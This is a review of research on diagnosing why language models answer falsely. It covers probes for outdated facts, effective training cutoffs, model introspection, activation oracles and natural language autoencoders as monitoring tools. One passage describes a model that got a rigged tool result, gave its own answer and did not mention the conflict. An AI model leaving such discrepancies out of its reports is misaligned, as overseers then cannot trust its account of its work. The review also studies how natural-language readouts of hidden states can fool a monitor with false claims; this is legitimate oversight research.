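The researchers wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts of four kinds: who heads a government, who coaches a team, who chairs an organisation and who owns a company or other asset. Each question specifies a year between 2010 and 2026. Each holder's start and end dates came from Wikidata, a public database. The six models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and their training cutoffs, the dates their training data end, ranged from September 2022 to June 2024.

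A fact counts as changed if the correct officeholder for the year in the question took office after the model's cutoff. The researchers matched each answer against the list of officeholders and sorted it into one of five states.

| State | Changed since the cutoff? | Whom the answer names | Llama-2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | 279 | 763 |
| Anachronism | No | A former holder, wrong for that year | 130 | 545 |
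| Stale recall | Yes | A holder who had left before the cutoff | 190 | 71 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff, since replaced | 165 | 56 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list | 864 | 135 |

Most of the remaining answers were other wrong answers about unchanged facts.

The clearest case of outdated knowledge is the obsolete-current state, in which an answer was correct when training ended but no longer is. "Galtier" would have been such an answer. Stale answers such as "Tuchel" were already out of date when training ended, so some of them may also involve a failure to recall a later holder of the position.

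In every model, most false answers about changed facts were confabulations, from 52% in Gemma 2 9B to 86% in Qwen2.5 7B. When the right answer was outside their training data, the models more often named someone who had never held the office than a former holder.

### A probe for changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict whether a fact had changed, using the hidden state at the first meaningful token of the model's answer. No fact appeared in both the training and test sets.

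The year in the question is a confound. A question about 2012 can never concern a change after the cutoff, but a question about 2025 often does, so a probe could score well just by detecting the year. To control for this, the researchers trained and tested the probe only on questions about years after the cutoff. This lowered its AUROC by 0.07 on average and changed which layer worked best in five of the six models.

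| Model | Changed facts, all years | Changed facts, years after the cutoff | Stale recall against confabulation | Stale answers that an entropy threshold missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.975 | 0.951 | 0.965 | 60% of 190 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.973 | 0.929 | 0.990 | 40% of 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.959 | 0.932 | 0.987 | 37% of 76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.961 | 0.854 | 0.889 | 72% of 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.961 | 0.825 | 0.939 | 53% of 71 |
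| Gemma 2 2B | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.995 | 68% of 41 |

Methods based on entropy, token probability, truth or correctness had average AUROCs of only 0.49–0.57 on the questions about later years. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that such methods are inherently unable to detect outdated knowledge.

The low scores in this comparison don't show that the other methods fail to detect outdated answers. Those methods search for wrong or uncertain answers, and the models also answered most questions about unchanged facts wrongly (76–92% across all years). Suppose every answer about a changed fact is wrong, along with 80% of the answers about unchanged facts. A perfect error detector would give all the wrong answers the same score, so its AUROC for finding changed facts would be 0.2 + 0.8/2, or 0.60. With the actual error rates, it would be between 0.54 and 0.62.

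### Confidence in stale answers

Entropy only partly separates stale answers from right ones. Mean entropy was 1.12 for right answers, 1.99 for stale ones and 2.93 for confabulations, so the models were less certain of stale answers than of right ones on average. But the groups overlapped heavily, and the models were more confident in 31% of stale answers than in the median right answer. A threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy, which flags the most uncertain fifth of answers, caught 45% of stale answers on average. This is better than chance but far too low a rate to rely on.

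Elbadry and colleagues attribute the misses to the model giving the same outdated name in every sample. The averages fit this explanation poorly. If the unit is nats, an entropy of 1.99 corresponds to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens, so many outdated answers would probably vary between samples. Outdated knowledge may produce less consistent answers than one would expect from a model that has a definite fact to retrieve.

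A second probe separated stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89–0.99. The researchers call the two indistinguishable in the output, although their mean entropies differ by almost 1. The probe may be detecting how familiar the subject is. A model is more likely to have learned the former coaches of a famous club than those of an obscure one, and Cheang and colleagues found that hidden states differ greatly depending on whether the model has recalled something about the subject. Comparing stale answers and confabulations about equally well-known subjects would test this.

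### Independence from truth and uncertainty

Elbadry and colleagues also claim that the direction for changed facts is orthogonal to the directions for correctness and uncertainty. They ran five tests.

| Test | Result for changed facts |
|---|---|
| Cosine between probe directions | At most 0.14 in size |
| Correlation between probe scores | At most 0.12 in size with correctness and 0.20 with uncertainty |
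| Remove the correctness and uncertainty directions, then retrain the probe | AUROC changes by at most 0.001 |
| Remove ten directions for correctness or ten for uncertainty, then retrain | AUROC changes by at most 0.012 |
| Cosine between differences of group averages | 0.09–0.60 in size |

The first four results support independence, but the last shows substantial overlap in some models. The researchers attribute the overlap to features that affect several averages at once, such as unfamiliarity with the subject, and argue that these features don't affect a trained probe.

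The removal tests are also rather insensitive. Correctness and uncertainty are correlated in these models, with coefficients between −0.13 and −0.40, yet removing ten directions for one property changed the AUROC for the other by at most 0.020. After a few directions are removed, a new probe can usually find the same information elsewhere in the hidden state.

The result also depends on the questions. If a model had learned every office-holder up to its cutoff, it would answer correctly about every unchanged fact and incorrectly about every changed one. The labels "changed" and "wrong" would then be identical, another case of perfect aliasing. They differ in this study largely because the models gave wrong answers about so many unchanged facts. In a larger model that has learned most of the office-holders, a correctness probe trained on questions about recent years might detect outdated answers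 quite well.

### What the probe might be reading

A model's weights can't contain a record of a change that happened after its training data ended. Suppose two clubs had equally successful coaches at the cutoff, and one club dismissed its coach two months later. A probe that scores this club higher must be using signs that a change was likely.

One such sign is how often the answer to that type of question changes. Suppose that, in a set of 100 questions about coaches and 100 about owners, 90% of the coaches and 10% of the owners have changed. A classifier that always ranked coaches above owners would have an AUROC of 0.90 without using any information about the individual clubs or companies. Models do seem to represent how changeable a fact is. *MuLan* (2024) found that classifiers could separate changeable facts from fixed ones using a model's representations. In one comparison of facts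 with similar frequency, they were about 85–95% accurate, against 46% for a classifier that used frequency alone.

Some individual changes are predictable. Llama-2 named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, but text from before its cutoff could have stated that Wolf's final term would end in January 2023.

The year still matters even after the control. The longer the time since the cutoff, the more likely a change becomes, as this example with invented rates shows:

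| Years since the cutoff | Changed, if half of coaches leave each year | Changed, if 5% of owners sell each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |

A probe that combined the year with the type of office could therefore do well on facts it was not trained on. Elbadry and colleagues did not test a method that uses only these two inputs, so it is hard to tell how much the hidden states add. Such a baseline could be strong, since in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) a small classifier given only the question was better than GPT-4.1 and other large models at judging whether the answer would change over time.

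The probe might also detect competition between several possible holders of an office. *When Facts Change* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2025) points out that training data can contain both old and current versions of a fact. An office that changes hands often will have many versions, so it is difficult to tell whether the probe is detecting competition or expected turnover.

The probe may instead pick up how recently the model learned about a subject. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model in six stages and found that a probe could tell whether a subject came from the first or last stage with over 90% accuracy, even for subjects missing from the probe's training data.

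### The same prompt in models with different cutoffs

To rule out explanations based on the prompt, Elbadry and colleagues gave two models identical prompts about facts that had changed between the models' cutoffs, and scored each model with its own probe. Across twelve pairs of models, the one with the earlier cutoff had the higher score 97.5–99.8% of the time. They conclude that the probe measures each model's knowledge.

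This test uses the same year for each model, but the year's distance from the cutoff differs between models. For example, 2024 is more than a year after Llama-2's cutoff but close to Qwen2.5's. Each probe was also trained on labels based on its own model's cutoff. So two probes that used only the year and the type of office would have learned different thresholds, and they could disagree about the same prompt as the study found.

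The study dates Mistral 7B's cutoff to September 2023 and Llama 3.1 8B's to December 2023. On 128 questions about facts that changed between those dates, Mistral's probe score was higher 99.2% of the time. However, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMLagBench* that Llama 3.1 8B's knowledge of news events dropped sharply in March 2023, and that the 70-billion-parameter version had its last drop in September 2023. If Llama 3.1 8B learned little about the autumn of 2023, it should have been about as ignorant of these changes as Mistral, and probes that read the models' knowledge should have given similar scores. The near-perfect separation suggests that the probes were instead following the cutoff dates used to label their training data. This evidence is indirect, since a model can still learn some facts from after a sharp drop.

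The probes had probably also been trained on some of the questions. The comparison of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 used 985 questions, but the test set held only a fifth of the facts, or about 700 questions. Unless the researchers retrained the probes for this experiment, the rest must have come from the training set.

A stricter test would use one model and compare changed and unchanged facts about the same type of office in the same year, so that both groups were equally far from the cutoff. If the probe still separated them, it would have to be using something specific to each fact.

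### Removing the direction

Elbadry and colleagues next tested whether a related direction affects the answers. They took the difference between the average hidden states for stale and right answers about heads of government and removed this direction while the models answered. None of 300 answers changed in Llama-2, and 4–9% changed in three other models.

One possible reason is that the models don't use the information when they choose a name. Another is that other parts of the hidden state also carry it. The removed direction also differs from the one the probe learned, so the probe's signal may have remained intact. Even if a model used the signal, it would help it little in naming the new holder, because its weights don't link that person to the office. A better measure would be whether the model warns that its answer may be out of date.

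When the researchers strengthened the direction by adding it at the average length of a hidden state, the score of the stale name fell by 1.7 to 6.5 in the five models tested, while the current holder's score rose by 0.03 to 4.0. The models can't have been retrieving appointments made after their cutoffs, so the new holders' scores may have risen because many of these people were already prominent in the same field, as Luis Enrique was in football.

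The effects were similar for many right answers and confabulations. Elbadry and colleagues interpret the direction as representing competition between holders. In Che and Li's terms, strong steering shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally uses it.

The study's four relations have clear start and end dates, so its results may not apply to medical advice or scientific opinion, which can change gradually. The researchers leave open whether the pattern holds in much larger models. The estimates for Qwen2.5 are based on very few stale answers, and the 95% interval for its second probe runs from 0.76 to 0.98.

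### Measuring a model's effective cutoff

All of these labels depend on a cutoff date, and a single date describes a model's knowledge poorly. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, defined a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that best matches what the model learned. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured each version's perplexity:

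perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *P*(*x*ᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i*. Perplexity is low when the model gives the text a high probability, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, the minimum came in March 2020, the date of the dataset's copy of Wikipedia. The RedPajama models had a copy from March 2023 in their training data, but their minimum was around mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in that data were versions from before 2023. Web crawls contain many old copies of these pages, and the filters that remove duplicates miss pages that differ only in details such as citation numbers.

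Cheng and colleagues also found a much earlier effective cutoff for Wikipedia in Llama-2, but they could not check this because its training data are not public. This may help explain the answer "Tuchel". If most copies of PSG's page in the training data dated from 2018 to 2020, the data would have named Tuchel as the current coach far more often than Galtier.

Measuring perplexity requires access to token probabilities, but testing a model with dated questions requires only its answers. Pęzik and colleagues asked 1,713 questions about news events and used an algorithm to find the dates at which scores fell. Two newer studies used financial and economic facts. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 US facts. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions about China and the US dated up to September 2026.

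| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Subject of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | March 2023 | News |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Drops in February and September 2023 | News |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Mid-2021 | US economy and finance |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Chinese and US finance |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Chinese and US finance |
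| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Chinese and US finance |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Chinese and US finance |

The two rows for Llama 3.3 70B show how much the kind of fact matters. Exact prices and economic figures probably appear less often in training text than major news stories, so a model may stop recalling them much earlier.

The estimated date also depends on how the cutoff is defined. Li and colleagues use the month in which accuracy reaches its lower level, which marks the end of the decline. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the decline began in October 2025 and reached the lower level in March 2026 for market movements but in August for economic and policy news. In medicine, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy fell roughly steadily as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the stated cutoff.

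An answer about a football coach is best diagnosed with a cutoff estimated from questions about football coaches. If accuracy on those questions is already falling for the period the answer concerns, the answer may be wrong because the model never learned of a coaching change, even one that came before the stated cutoff.

### Asking with explicit dates

A series of dated questions can also show where a model's knowledge of one subject ends. For PSG, one could ask about 2017, 2019, mid-2021, October 2022 and 2026.

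| Answers in order | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Emery, Tuchel, Pochettino, Galtier, Galtier | The model learned every change up to its cutoff, and its last answer is outdated |
| Emery, Tuchel, Tuchel, Tuchel, Tuchel | Its knowledge of the club stops early, or it fails to recall the later coaches |
| Tuchel every time | The year has too little effect, or the model has learned only one coach |
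| Emery, Tuchel, then people who never coached PSG | The model confabulates once its knowledge runs out |

Rewording the questions about 2021 and 2022 would help explain the second pattern. If the model then consistently answered "Pochettino" or "Galtier", its earlier answers were recall failures.

The year in a prompt can influence the models that Elbadry and colleagues studied. For each model, they took 33 to 133 pairs of prompts that differed only in the year, and copied hidden states from one run to the other. In the early layers, copying the state at the year was enough to restore the original preference between two holders. In later layers it had almost no effect, because the information had moved to the subject or to the end of the prompt. They kept only pairs in which the year made a clear difference, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model ignores the year.

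Right answers about recent years can also be misleading. If an office hasn't changed hands, a model that repeats the last holder it learned will be right about years for which it has no data. Qian and colleagues had the same problem with economic figures. Repeating the previous month's value gave the right option for 47% of their numerical questions, so they excluded those questions when measuring knowledge. A test on office-holders can likewise ask only about offices that have recently changed hands.

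Asking a model about a date is different from telling it to answer as if that date were today. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume an earlier date and predict a value, the share of answers that included a claim to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. The instruction did not keep the model from using later facts, so it can't show what a model with an earlier cutoff would have answered.

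### Comparing an answer with a dated record

Where a record of past holders exists, Elbadry and colleagues' sorting procedure is itself a simple test. It requires one answer from the model, a dated list of holders and an estimate of the model's cutoff, but no access to hidden states. If the model names a former holder, that suggests outdated knowledge, while a name missing from the list suggests confabulation.

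Both inferences can fail. A model that guesses a famous coach may name someone who did once coach the club. The study's matching rules also accept a surname alone, so they could count a relative or an unrelated person with the same surname as a match. One could estimate how often such accidental matches occur by comparing each answer with the lists of other, similar clubs. If answers about PSG, such as "Tuchel", matched those lists nearly as often as PSG's own, a match would be weak evidence of what the model had stored.

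Most questions have no such list, so the diagnosis has to rely on a prediction of how long the answer stays true. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) trained models to predict this and found that discarding short-lived facts made a system's confidence match its accuracy better. The method can identify an answer that is likely to be out of date, but it can't show that the fact has changed or that the model ever knew the old version.

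## Asking for the cause in words

The easiest way to find out why a model gave a wrong answer is to ask it. This takes one more question and doesn't require a list of past office-holders, repeated sampling or access to hidden states. A newer approach trains a second model to translate the first model's hidden states into English. Both produce explanations that anyone can read, but it is hard to tell whether they are true.

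### Explanations after an error

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer: a male aged 17, a female aged 28 or a male aged 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and the weaker models usually matched it to an adult. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the right labels and asked the model to explain its choices. Only four explanations attributed errors to the texts or the task.

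The table shows accuracy and stated confidence when the models saw the answers without any context, and how often their explanations used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping".

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 14% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 4% |
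| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 60% |

DeepSeek V4's explanations contained self-criticism most often, but it was the least accurate and most confident model. Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis does not track the quality of its judgement. That conclusion rests mainly on DeepSeek's results. Among the other five models, explanations from the more accurate ones mentioned stereotypes more often, even though those models had fewer errors to explain. The study used only three texts, and it counted word patterns without checking what each explanation meant.

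The study did not test whether the explanations were true. "I stereotyped formal writing as adult" may well be the right diagnosis, but anyone who read the session and knew the labels could suggest it, so giving that explanation doesn't require any access to how the model chose.

The same would apply to the question about PSG's coach. If someone told Llama-2 that the right answer was Luis Enrique, it might reply that its training data ended before his appointment. That would be true whether the model had retrieved an old fact, ignored the year or followed a strong association with Tuchel.

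### What would count as self-knowledge

A model's explanation is better than an outsider's guess only if it draws on something the outsider can't see. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this privileged access. The report must depend on internal states beyond what the input provides. For introspection, they also require the model to represent facts about its own states, such as "my answer was a guess". A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state became unusually long could be accurate without meeting this second condition. For an overseer who only wants a diagnosis, a simple mechanism that reliably reported guesses would be as useful as introspection.

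Privileged access is hard to demonstrate, because the answer can often be predicted from the input alone. In one test, Llama 3 70B had to predict how strongly its own layers favoured a stored fact when the prompt contradicted it, choosing from three categories. It was right 46% of the time. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the input vectors for just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", which was right 50% of the time. The model's success might therefore reflect how familiar the names are.

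A fair test for false answers would hold the text fixed and vary the cause. Researchers could teach an outdated fact to one copy of a model, leave another copy ignorant, find questions where both give the same wrong answer, and ask each copy to explain it. If the explanations differed in line with the true cause, the difference would have to come from inside the models.

### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used a related design, setting a model's internal state and then asking the model about it. Lindsey obtained a direction for a concept such as "dust" by recording the model's hidden states for "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the direction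 to the hidden states while the model read the end of the prompt and replied.

A trial counted as a success only if the model first reported an injection and then named the concept correctly. Otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The same injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement can't explain the result.

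The reports depended on the hidden states, but most trials failed. Successful reports also came with details that nobody could verify, such as how the injected thought "felt". If a model's explanations of its own errors work the same way, they may get the main cause right but include invented details.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The model's account of its earlier output thus depended on its earlier hidden states, but the account was false, because Lindsey had written the word.

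Singh and colleagues question whether models that report an injection are detecting the injection itself. Injection trials are unusual and normal trials aren't, so a model could succeed just by noticing that something is odd. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced the basic result, often called these trials injections. Both models still couldn't tell these trials from injection trials when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options. The researchers could not repeat the test on the Claude models.

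If a model can detect only that something is odd, its report might flag an answer for checking, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was a missing fact or a misleading question.

### Activation oracles

The alternative is to let a second model read the hidden states. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer any question about another model's states. The procedure has four steps.

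1. Run the studied model on a text and record its hidden states at one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains one placeholder token for each recorded state, followed by a question such as "What is this person's favourite food?"
3. In an early layer of the oracle, add each recorded state *v* to the state *h* at its placeholder, rescaled to the same length: *h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖
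4. Let the oracle answer in words.

The oracle starts as a copy of the studied model. It was trained on about a million examples to answer questions about hidden instructions, classify texts and predict the words before or after a passage. Some of the classification questions asked whether a statement was true, so the oracle's judgments of truth may have the same confounds as a linear probe's.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles can read stored facts by training models on invented biographies of 100 people. They then gave each model only a person's name and asked an oracle, which had never seen the biographies, for the person's country, favourite food and other attributes. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. Neither the prompt nor the oracle's weights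 contained the facts, so the improvement is good evidence that some information came from the hidden states.

These rates are far too low to diagnose ignorance. The trained models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, so the oracles missed most of what the models had learned. The oracles also frequently guess when they have little information, because they were never trained to express uncertainty.

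### Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle needs a question, and the question may suggest an answer. Natural language autoencoders avoid this by describing a hidden state without being asked anything specific. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the studied model together:

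1. The verbaliser receives one hidden state *h* and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a new vector *ĥ*.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² as small as possible.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average hidden state. Always producing *h̄* would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6–0.8.

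This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The descriptions stay in ordinary English because both copies first train on summaries that another Claude model wrote of the preceding text, and because a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting from that style.

The descriptions can still suggest useful explanations. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method for tracing influences between features supported this.

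The descriptions also contain many invented claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which they compared with the text itself, because there is no similar record for checking a claim that the model "is guessing".

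### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurate reconstruction can't validate such claims. A description only has to contain enough information to pick out the right vector. "PSG, head coach, Tuchel" might be enough, and then adding "recalled from an old article" or "chosen by guesswork" would barely change the score. If the extra words improved the score, that would show they moved the vector closer to the target, which a false phrase can also do.

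Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well the reconstructor can tell true descriptions from false ones. It ranked the true description of a hidden state above descriptions of other states in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim, it ranked the true version higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is barely distinguishable from chance. The test used one autoencoder and only claims that could be checked against the conversation, which should be easier to judge than claims about what a model knows.

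Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran the test closest to diagnosing a cause, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and checked whether the answer changed, to establish whether the mark had caused the error. Another model then tried to infer the cause from the autoencoder's description.

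Changes to the training method made the descriptions substantially more accurate about the text but did not improve this diagnosis. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what a model would have done under a different prompt. They cite separate work led by Adam Karvonen, in which several methods based on hidden states predicted this no better than reading the transcript did. That would seriously limit diagnosis, because the causes of a false answer differ in what would have changed the answer.

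### Facts that come from the translator

Translators are language models, so they also have facts stored in their weights. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) first showed that common tests can't detect when a translator uses these stored facts. On questions such as what a country's currency is, a trained translator with access to Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states was right 64% of the time on average, the same as the ordinary Llama model when it saw only the text.

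They then used invented people with invented attributes to control which model knew the facts. One method, Patchscopes, inserts a hidden state into a model without training the model that receives it to translate. The other trains the translator to answer questions, much like an activation oracle. The table shows how often each method produced the right attribute, averaged over six attributes.

| Which model had learned the facts | Patchscopes | Trained translator |
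|---|---|---|
| Only the studied model | 0% | 0% |
| Both models | 35% | 24% |
| Only the translator | 37% | 27% |

The top row comes from a version with different people and more possible answers, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. In the bottom row, a faithful translator would score 0%, because the studied model had never learned the facts. Both methods did about as well as they did when the studied model knew the facts. Some of the right answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but even to guess, the translator had to draw on values that only it had learned.

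This fault defeats any attempt to distinguish ignorance from recall failure, because a model that lacks a fact would appear to have it whenever its translator does. Suppose an overseer uses a newer model to translate Llama-2's hidden states and asks who coaches PSG in 2026. If the translator answers "Luis Enrique", Llama-2 appears to have stored the right name and failed to produce it. Llama-2's training cutoff exposes the mistake here, but nothing would expose it for an obscure fact from before the cutoff.

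Using a copy of the studied model as the translator reduces the problem, because the two start with the same facts. But if the copy gives the right answer, the fact may have come from the copy's weights rather than the hidden state. The right answer would then be evidence that the studied model had stored the fact, much as a right answer to a reworded question would be, but not that the fact was active when the model gave its false answer. Training the copy to translate may also teach it new facts.

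*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates reading from answering. Its translator first reconstructs the text that the studied model read, without seeing a question, and another model then answers from that reconstruction. This recovered up to 17 percentage points more of the text's general meaning and up to 9 points more of its details than the best earlier method. A person can also inspect the reconstruction. However, a perfect reconstruction of "Who coaches PSG in 2026?" is just that question, which doesn't show whether the studied model knows the answer.

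Researchers therefore need to test a translator on facts that it knows and the studied model does not. These could be events after the studied model's cutoff, or invented facts taught only to the translator. Let *k* be how often the translator gives the right answer on these facts, and *r* how often it does so when both models know the fact. A right answer then multiplies the odds that the studied model knows the fact by *r*/*k*. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, this ratio was about 0.9 for both methods, so a right answer was no evidence that the studied model knew the fact. If *r* were still 35% but *k* were only 1%, the ratio would be 35.

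Invented facts are a better control than recent events, because researchers can match them to the questions they want to diagnose. Recent events may involve less familiar subjects, which could make *k* look lower than it is for older facts. Even with *k* near zero, if a translator finds only a third of the stored facts, its failure to name the answer would be weak evidence of ignorance.

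## Choosing a response to each cause

The right response to a false answer depends on its cause. For example, a web search can supply a fact missing from the model's weights, but it can't show which of two questions the user meant.

| Cause | Response that fits | Response that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance or outdated knowledge | Search, or retrain the model if many users need the fact | More thinking, which may only elaborate a guess |
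| Misreading | Ask the user what they meant, or restate the detail the model overlooked | Search, which may find good evidence for the wrong question |
| Recall failure | Rephrase the question, start a new conversation or allow more thinking | Abstention, which withholds an answer the model could give |
| Confabulation | Abstain, unless a search can find the fact | A clarifying question, which leads to another guess |

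The first and last rows overlap because a model that confabulates lacks the fact. The choice between searching and abstaining then depends on whether any source contains that fact. Llama-2 could have found out who coached PSG in 2026 by searching, but a search probably wouldn't turn up a private person's birthday.

In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) argue that fixes should match the causes of errors. If a bank's model quotes an old interest rate, for example, they consider retraining it inefficient when it could look up the current rate.

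The best measurements come from Kim and colleagues, who found that existing methods corrected far more of the errors that rephrasing could fix than of other errors. Methods that add outside knowledge flagged all types of error at similar rates, so they also retrieved documents for errors that rephrasing could have fixed. The researchers therefore recommend rephrasing before searching.

But rephrasing works better as a test than as a remedy. Kim and colleagues had an answer key, so they could tell when a paraphrase had produced the right answer. A user would see only conflicting answers. Even when some paraphrases worked, the majority usually failed, so choosing the most common answer would often give a wrong one.

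### The harm of a mismatch

"Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" has two answers. Merry Clayton sang on the Rolling Stones' recording, and Lisa Fischer sang the part on tour. If the user means the tour, a search for the song's credits may return Clayton's name and a reliable source for it. That answer would be wrong for this user, and the citation would make the mistake harder to notice. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, argue that search can't resolve such cases because the model doesn't know what to look for or finds conflicting information, but they did not test this.

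They did measure the opposite mismatch, in which a model gets a clearer question but lacks the fact. When they replaced ambiguous questions with clarified versions, accuracy rose by less than 5 percentage points in five of six models. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained almost 10 points and was already the most accurate model.

More thinking can also be the wrong response. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, such as school mathematics problems with one number missing. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to stop reasoning once they noticed. They still handled unanswerable questions worse than answerable ones, and the gap was larger than in versions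 of the same models without reasoning training. The models typically mentioned the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway.

The researchers trained four models with a reward that discourages this:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5*c* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here *c* is 1 if the model answers correctly or rightly declines and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in its reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 5 and rightly declines after sentence 20 scores 0.625. If it instead declines after sentence 5, it scores 1.

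Training shortened the reasoning by 44% on average and improved abstention by about 15–18 percentage points (the paper gives two figures), but accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. The improvement in abstention may not extend to facts missing from the weights, since Şenol and colleagues found that the two kinds of caution were almost unrelated.

### Letting the model choose

Baan and colleagues found that, by default, the models they tested asked a clarifying question or abstained on only 3% of questions. They try to improve this with belief-augmented generation, which involves showing a model its own varied answers.

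1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A new prompt shows it all ten answers and explains how to interpret them. Conflicting facts are a reason to abstain, answers to different readings are a reason to ask the user, and agreement is a reason to answer.
3. The model chooses one of these responses and writes it.

If the model asks for clarification, another model replies as the user. The first model can then repeat the process before it answers or abstains. The table shows accuracy on 1,832 real Google searches, many of them ambiguous. The last column gives each model's result with the best of three prompts for that model.

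| Model | Original question | Clarified question | Belief-augmented, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 34% | 36% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 45% | 50% | 56% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 25% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33% | 34% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40% | 43% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 69% | 70% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 12.4 percentage points after one round and 18.5 after two. But accuracy counts only the questions a model answered, so it can rise without any new right answers. Qwen3 8B's usual accuracy on the questions it abstained from was only about 9%. If it abstained on 40 questions out of 100, it would lose about 3 of its 33 right answers and keep 30 out of 60, so abstention alone would raise its accuracy from 33% to 50%. Baan and colleagues confirm that abstention produced most of the gain in the Qwen3 models.

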